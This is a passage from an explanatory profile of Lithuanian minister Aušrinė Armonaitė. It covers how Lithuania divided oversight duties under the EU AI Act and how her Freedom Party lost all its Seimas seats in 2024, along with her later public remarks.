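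They found no national plan for using AI in the public sector. The government's planning documents did not include the 2019 strategy, and they set no AI goals for public institutions that came with funding and someone responsible for meeting them. The ministry had said in July 2024 that it had built proposals from the strategy and the action plan into its funding measures. Both can be true, since a ministry can fund AI projects without a plan for the whole public sector. But the ministry lacked comprehensive information on which AI systems institutions were using and had set no indicators for the computing power they would need.

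The findings on risk are worse. Of the 22 institutions, 18 did not identify or assess the risks of their AI projects, and none had done an impact assessment or made a plan to reduce the risks. The institutions told the auditors that the risks mattered but that they had no methods for managing them. Nineteen lacked national guidance on how to use AI. The defence ministry, which runs cybersecurity policy, was responsible for some of this, but Armonaitė's ministry was responsible for AI policy, and the auditors addressed six of their seven recommendations to it.

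The ministry told the auditors that it would put into national law only what the AI Act required, because it wanted to avoid over-regulation. That is a defensible reason to spare companies a second set of rules, but a weaker reason to leave public institutions without guidance, since guidance need not create new legal duties.

### Dividing the work under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 20 days after the EU published it in its Official Journal on 12 July. A recital in the Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 amendment confirms this date. The ministry's releases give 2 August, probably through confusion with 2 August 2026, when most of the rules were originally due to apply.

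Each country needs at least one "notifying authority", which approves the organisations that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use. A second Kurk Lietuvai project, from March to September 2024, designed Lithuania's AI governance model. Kurk Lietuvai's *National artificial intelligence (AI) governance* (2024) described existing support for AI innovation as fragmented and without national priorities, so the project was meant to organise both the supervision of AI and the promotion of innovation.

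Armonaitė's ministry proposed giving the first job to the Innovation Agency and the second to the Communications Regulatory Authority (RRT). The RRT would also be the single point of contact for the public, businesses and other countries, and the Innovation Agency would run the sandbox. The ministry announced this plan on 29 July 2024, three weeks before the project finished the final version of its model, so it had probably made the main choice early.

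A face-recognition system is a useful example because it is one of the few kinds of AI for which the Act can require outside certification. Suppose a Lithuanian company makes a system that identifies people in a stadium crowd and wants to sell it to the stadium's owner. The Act classes this as high-risk, and Article 43 determines how the company must prove that it complies. (The EU amended Article 43 in 2026; the steps here follow the text of 2024.)

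The answer depends on whether the company has applied harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write so that companies can test against the Act's general requirements. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a company that has applied them can either check its own system or use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify AI systems. This company has not applied them, so it must use a notified body, which examines its quality management and technical documentation. A company must also use one if the standards don't exist yet and the European Commission has not issued specifications to replace them.

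Before this, the Innovation Agency assesses whether a company, university or research institute is fit to be a notified body, but it does not certify the face-recognition system itself. It might have no role in this case, because the company can choose a notified body from another EU country. For systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

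Once the system has its certificate, the company can put it on the market. Under Armonaitė's proposal, the RRT would then supervise it. The company could also have tested the system in the sandbox before certification. The system would still have needed a certificate, but Article 57 of the Act requires notified bodies to take a good sandbox report into account, which could speed up certification.

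### One agency as promoter and overseer

The Innovation Agency's main job is to help companies grow, and the same bill had it assess the growth potential of start-ups that want public support. As the notifying authority, it must also be willing to turn down weak certifiers (notified bodies), even if that slows the AI companies it is trying to help. Some of the universities and companies that apply may also receive its grants.

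Her ministry presented the supervisory duty of assessing certifiers as another form of business support. In *EIMIN initiative accelerates development of artificial intelligence in Lithuania*, released when the bill went to the Seimas on 25 November 2024, vice-minister Erika Kuročkina said these assessments would help strengthen the country's innovation ecosystem.

The Act allows one agency to both give advice and assess certifiers, within limits. Article 28 requires a notifying authority to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies it assesses, and bars it from certifying systems itself or selling consultancy services. The agency's advice in the sandbox is free, so it appears to be allowed. The bigger safeguard in Armonaitė's design is that the agency does not supervise AI products, so if it were too lenient with a certifier, the RRT could still act against an unsafe system. Another argument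 for the arrangement is practical, since a small country has few AI specialists and would struggle to staff a separate body for each role.

The tension is therefore real but limited, and it depends on how carefully the agency works. Its paperwork-only checks on the defence innovation vouchers are not encouraging. Its independence from the ministry has also come into question more recently. In October 2026, Lrytas' *Inovacijų agentūros vadovų paskyrimai kelia klausimų* (2026) reported that six of nine newly appointed managers had previously worked under the same vice-minister. A dismissed employee objected that the agency had appointed them without competitions. The ministry denied that the vice-minister had influenced the decisions. The appointments came almost two years after Armonaitė left and had nothing to do with AI, but they matter because the agency is supposed to judge certifiers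 impartially.

### What happened after her term

Armonaitė left office before the Seimas voted on her bill. The new parliament adopted it on 14 January 2025, more than six months before the EU's deadline for naming the authorities, and kept the division of duties. According to the ministry's *Seimas approves amendments to accelerate the development of artificial intelligence in Lithuania* (2025), many of the provisions were to apply from 1 April. The new vice-minister, Andžej Trachimovič, praised the bill much as Armonaitė had, as a way for Lithuanian companies to innovate faster and compete abroad.

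The sandbox took longer. Armonaitė's ministry said in November 2024 that Lithuania was becoming one of the first EU countries to launch one. Her successor, Lukas Savickas, presented the project in September 2025, with €3 million from the EU. Trend News Agency reported that the Innovation Agency would introduce it by the end of that month and that the first group of companies would benefit in early 2026. Yet in October 2026 a Seimas committee still described the sandbox as something the agency would create. This may only mean that the legal framework was unfinished, but it leaves unclear how much testing had taken place by then.

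The 2025 amendments named the authorities but left much of the detail open, including how the RRT would share its work with existing industry regulators, which a further law settled. Under the model in ELTA's *Ekonomikos ir inovacijų komitetas* (2026), the Bank of Lithuania supervises AI in finance, the State Labour Inspectorate supervises it in employment, and the State Data Protection Inspectorate supervises biometric systems. The RRT coordinates them and remains the contact point. The company with the face-recognition system would therefore now answer mainly to the data protection inspectorate, not to the RRT as Armonaitė had proposed.

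Under the decentralised model, each regulator already knows its industry, but scarce AI expertise is spread across more institutions. According to ELTA's *Ateities komitetas* (2026), the RRT's chair, Jūratė Šovienė, called the model both a strength and a challenge, because it would work only if every regulator had the necessary skills. The Seimas's Committee for the Future asked for yearly reports to parliament and a public map of each regulator's competences.

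The bill kept the Innovation Agency as the notifying authority and sandbox operator, and also had it advise companies on complying with the Act and run activities to improve AI literacy, according to ELTA's *Numatoma sukurti dirbtinio intelekto sistemos teisinį reguliavimą* (2026). The Seimas passed the law on 5 November 2026 by 92 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian parliament adopts law to implement EU AI Act* (2026). The law took effect on 1 December.

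By then the EU had postponed the rules that most of this system is meant to enforce. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as biometric identification and hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws were moved to 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The lack of standards was a particular problem for makers of biometric systems. Without standards, they could not choose to check their own products and would have needed checks by notified bodies, which many countries were not yet ready to approve. Lithuania had named its authorities early, but it too finished its detailed law only after the original date.

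## Why did the Freedom Party lose its seats in 2024, and what has she done since?

The Freedom Party lost all 11 of its seats in the 2024 election. About 56,400 people voted for its list on 13 October, fewer than the roughly 62,200 it needed, and it won no constituencies. The party had no members left in the Seimas when Armonaitė's AI bill reached it in November.

### How 56,000 votes produced no seats

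The party got 4.53 per cent of all ballots, according to LRT's *Armonaitė quits as Lithuania's Freedom Party leader after election loss* (2024), or 4.62 per cent of valid ballots, according to ALDE Party's *Liberals renew mandate in Lithuanian elections*. IFES's *Election for Seimas (Lithuanian Parliament)*, which uses the Central Electoral Commission's results, lists 1,244,617 ballots, of which 24,047 were invalid. The threshold of five per cent of all ballots was therefore 62,231 votes, and the party missed it by roughly 5,850.

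Without the threshold, the party's votes would have won it about four of the 70 list seats, but those seats went to the lists above the threshold. More than a fifth of valid list votes in 2024 went to parties below it.

The threshold doesn't apply in the constituencies, and three parties with less support than the Freedom Party got into the Seimas that way. The Electoral Action of Poles won three seats with 3.96 per cent of the valid list vote, the National Alliance one with 2.93 per cent, and the party of Artūras Zuokas, a former mayor of Vilnius, one with 0.77 per cent. The Polish party's voters are concentrated in and around Vilnius, so it can come first in a few constituencies. The Freedom Party was also strongest in the capital, but it competed there with the Homeland Union and the Liberal Movement for many of the same voters.

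The Freedom Party came closest to winning seats in three constituencies, where Armonaitė and two colleagues reached the second round on 27 October but lost. Turnout that day was 41.31 per cent, according to LRT's *Lithuania's parliamentary run-offs* (2024), compared with 52 per cent in the first round. The seat for Lithuanians abroad, which Armonaitė had won in 2020, went to Dalia Asanavičiūtė of the Homeland Union.

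### The European election four months earlier

In June 2024 the party had seemed to be in reasonable health. Its list for the European Parliament, led by Dainius Žalimas, a former president of the Constitutional Court, came fourth and won one of Lithuania's 11 seats. The number of votes gives a different impression from the share:

| Election | Turnout | Freedom Party votes | Share of valid votes | Seats |
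| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seimas, October 2020 | 47.8% | 107,093 | 9.45% | 11 of 141 |
| European Parliament, June 2024 | 28.9% | about 54,900 | 8.1% | 1 of 11 |
| Seimas, October 2024 | 52.2% | about 56,400 | 4.62% | 0 of 141 |

The party got slightly more votes in October than in June, but its share nearly halved because many more people voted and hardly any of the extra voters chose it. It probably had about 55,000 loyal supporters who voted for it both times, though this can't be proved from the totals. That many votes won it a seat in June, when fewer than three in ten eligible voters took part.

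So the party had lost much of its support before the autumn campaign, or at least the support of people who vote only in national elections. Low turnout can't explain the defeat, since nearly 70,000 more people voted in October 2024 than in October 2020. Keeping 58 per cent of its 2020 vote would have kept the party in the Seimas, but it got 53 per cent.

### An unpopular government and a rival liberal party

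Lithuanian voters have a habit of replacing their governments. Baltrukevičius, in *Įprasti Lietuvos politikos dėsniai 2024 m. Seimo rinkimuose*, sees 2024 as another swing of this political pendulum, after a difficult term in which the country went through several crises and declared a state of emergency over migrants crossing its border. The opposition Social Democrats came first and the Homeland Union second. The three coalition parties together lost 34 seats, but the losses were very uneven:

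| Party | Valid votes, 2020 | Valid votes, 2024 | Seats, 2020 | Seats, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland Union | 25.77% | 18.35% | 50 | 28 |
| Liberal Movement | 7.04% | 7.85% | 13 | 12 |
| Freedom Party | 9.45% | 4.62% | 11 | 0 |

The pendulum swing against the government explains why the coalition lost its majority, but not why the Freedom Party did so much worse than its partners. The Freedom Party lost almost half its votes. The Homeland Union, which supplied the prime minister and took most of the blame for what the government did, lost about a quarter, and the Liberal Movement gained votes. Baltrukevičius counts one other party that no longer passed the threshold, the Labour Party, even though it had spent the term in opposition.

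Competition for liberal voters explains more of the loss. The Liberal Movement won about 16,000 more votes than in 2020, nearly three times the Freedom Party's shortfall. It also strengthened its position in the large cities, according to ALDE Party, the European liberal alliance to which both parties belong. The Freedom Party's support was strongest in those cities. Between June and October 2024, the Liberal Movement's vote rose from under 37,000 to almost 96,000, while the Freedom Party's barely moved. Some liberals may have chosen the list that seemed more likely to win seats.

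But the Freedom Party lost about 50,700 votes, so even if all the Liberal Movement's extra votes had come from it, they would explain less than a third of the loss. Some former supporters must have stayed at home or gone elsewhere, perhaps to the Social Democrats, who doubled their share, or to the new Democrats "For Lithuania". The Liberal Movement may also have taken more Freedom Party voters than its net gain shows, if it lost some of its own. A survey that asked people how they had voted in both elections could settle this. The vote totals can show only that the rivalry was large enough to cost the party its seats but was not the main reason the party shrank.

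After the 2018 split, the two liberal parties together attracted more voters in 2020 than the single party had. In 2024 they still won about 12 per cent of all ballots between them, but more than a third of those votes elected nobody.

### Partnerships and cannabis

The party had asked people to vote for its programme, and its two best-known promises were still unfulfilled at the end of the term.

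The Seimas first voted on same-sex partnerships on 25 May 2021, soon after thousands of people had joined a "family march" in Vilnius against the idea. The bill got 63 votes and failed by two. It would have passed if all 74 coalition members had voted for it. Supporters tried again with a more cautious version, which called the relationship a "civil union". The Seimas let it proceed in May 2022 and approved it at the second of three stages a year later. The final vote never took place, because supporters didn't have a secure majority.

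Armonaitė blamed her coalition partners. In September 2023 she said that the Liberal Movement's parliamentary group had a very conservative wing that influenced decisions and possibly blocked the progressive agenda, and that the Christian Democrats within the Homeland Union were getting stronger. The first vote supports her main point, since some coalition members did not back the bill. But her party had only 11 seats and had joined a coalition with a largely conservative party. Threatening to leave over the bill would have put its three ministries at risk without winning over any opponents.

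The Seimas had not decriminalised possession of small amounts of cannabis by the 2024 election either.

The party's promise on partnerships was then partly fulfilled without the Seimas. On 17 April 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Civil Code could not reserve partnerships for a man and a woman. The code had provided for partnerships since 2001, but the provisions could not take effect until parliament passed a separate law on registering them, which it had never done. The court said that couples could ask judges to recognise their partnerships until such a law existed, and in August 2025 a Vilnius court did so for a same-sex couple for the first time. The party can fairly claim some credit, because Šimonytė's government, with the Freedom Party's Ewelina Dobrowolska as justice minister, had asked the Constitutional Court to examine the code. However, the ruling came six months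 too late to help the party with voters, and going to court is more cumbersome than registering a partnership under the law it had promised.

There is only indirect evidence on whether the broken promises lost the party the election. About half of its voters in Ramonaitė's survey had chosen it in 2020 for its programme or values, and people who vote for a programme have good reason to leave when it isn't carried out. Hardly any of them had mentioned cannabis, though, so the failure to deliver on that promise probably did little damage. Partnerships could have mattered more, but the voting figures can't separate disappointment over them from general dissatisfaction with the government. Disappointed voters also had no obvious alternative, since no larger party was more committed to partnerships, so they may have stopped voting.

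### The party without her

Armonaitė announced on Facebook on 3 November 2024 that she was resigning as party chair. She called the election result "a signal for both the party and me" and took responsibility for it, but did not discuss its causes. She said she would remain a member and help new and young politicians if they wanted it.

She wanted a congress that December to choose her successor. LRT reported that the party's statutes required a board member to lead the party in the meantime. It is unclear who did so, and for how long. Vytautas Mitalas became chair on 11 March 2026, sixteen months after she resigned. He had taken over her seat on Vilnius council in 2016 and later sat with her in the Seimas.

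The party he took over has one member of the European Parliament, 15 of the country's 1,473 municipal councillors and no mayors, although it started out in 2019 with the mayor of Vilnius. It has also lost Marius Matijošaitis, one of its three constituency winners from 2020. The Kaunas branch of the Liberal Movement announced in June 2026 that he was joining, according to Lrytas' *Prie Liberalų sąjūdžio jungiasi buvęs „laisvietis“ M. Matijošaitis* (2026). 15min's *Laisvės partija kandidatus į merus kelia dešimtyje savivaldybių* (2026) reported that the Freedom Party had approved candidates for mayor in ten of the 60 municipalities for the local elections of March 2027.

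### Africa and a return to public debate

Armonaitė largely disappeared from Lithuanian public life after the election. She spent part of early 2025 at the residency in Paris and then began working in Africa. Lrytas reported that by June 2026 she was dividing her time between Africa and Lithuania.

That month she gave several interviews. She told *ELTA kampas*, a programme of the news agency ELTA, that she had followed everything at home and had had things to say, but hadn't wanted to join an endless game of table tennis in which politicians answer each other's comments. Lrytas' *A. Armonaitė įvertino situaciją Lietuvoje* (2026) reported her main complaint, that Lithuania seemed to be on the threshold of civil war. She meant this "in the broadest sense" and hoped it would not become physical. Her examples ranged from rival basketball fans in Kaunas and Vilnius to the parties of left and right.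 She said everything had become black and white, and that a small country that depends on trade with the world needed to look for what its people had in common.

She thought some people had an interest in the division, since politicians with sharper positions get more airtime and clicks. Social media works this way, she said, and was becoming the main form of media. She acknowledged that the previous term had been far from peaceful and that the United States and western Europe had the same problem. Her description of how attention works is plausible, and her own civil war comparison was the kind of sharp phrase that gets clicks, but she offered no evidence that Lithuania had become more divided since she left office.

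She more specifically criticised the government for its silence over the theft of data on about half a million people from the Centre of Registers, the state body that keeps records on everything from real estate to health. According to Lrytas' *A. Armonaitė įvertino reakciją į RC duomenų vagystę* (2026), she had no doubt that the centre had told the economy ministry at once, and said that her own team would then have informed the public or ordered the centre to do so. The prime minister would have known as well. In her view, investigations and bureaucratic procedures did not excuse silence, because "if there is a will", there is a way to tell people.

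Nobody can test what the Šimonytė government would have done. But Armonaitė's complaint about the delay was not just partisan. President Gitanas Nausėda also said the public had found out too late, according to Vakarų ekspresas' *Nausėda* (2026).

Her other two points were about how the theft had happened. She wanted the interior ministry and prosecutors to explain who had taken the data and why they had been able to do it through the Migration Department. She also criticised how the state pays for its registers. Different ministries run different registers, other public bodies can take data from them without paying, and the economy ministry covers the cost. A body that gets data free has little reason to limit how much it takes. This is a sensible argument, and she made it while rejecting claims that her own government had neglected and underfunded the centre. But if the arrangement already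 existed when she was minister, she had been in a good position to change it.

Her forecasts about party politics were less accurate. Nemunas Dawn, a new party led by Remigijus Žemaitaitis, had come third in 2024 and joined the Social Democrats in government. In Lrytas' *A. Armonaitė* (2026), published on 5 June, she said the party was pro-Russian in its general direction, though not in every member, and that she would prefer it out of power. But she argued that every party in the Seimas benefited from having it in government, because the Social Democrats avoided a new round of bargaining over posts and the opposition had an ideal opponent. She thought Žemaitaitis would prefer to be thrown out so that he could present himself as a victim of the system, and that otherwise he would leave as the next election approached. By 20 June Nemunas Dawn had left the coalition, more than two years before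 that election. Armonaitė told Lrytas she hoped the country might now move a little faster, after a period in which criminal scandals had replaced any discussion of ideas.

On 25 June, the host of a Lrytas talk show asked Armonaitė whether she would return to politics. Lrytas introduced her as someone who had left active politics, and its written summary of the programme does not include her answer. She had kept her party membership. The next Seimas election is due in October 2028, when she will be 39.
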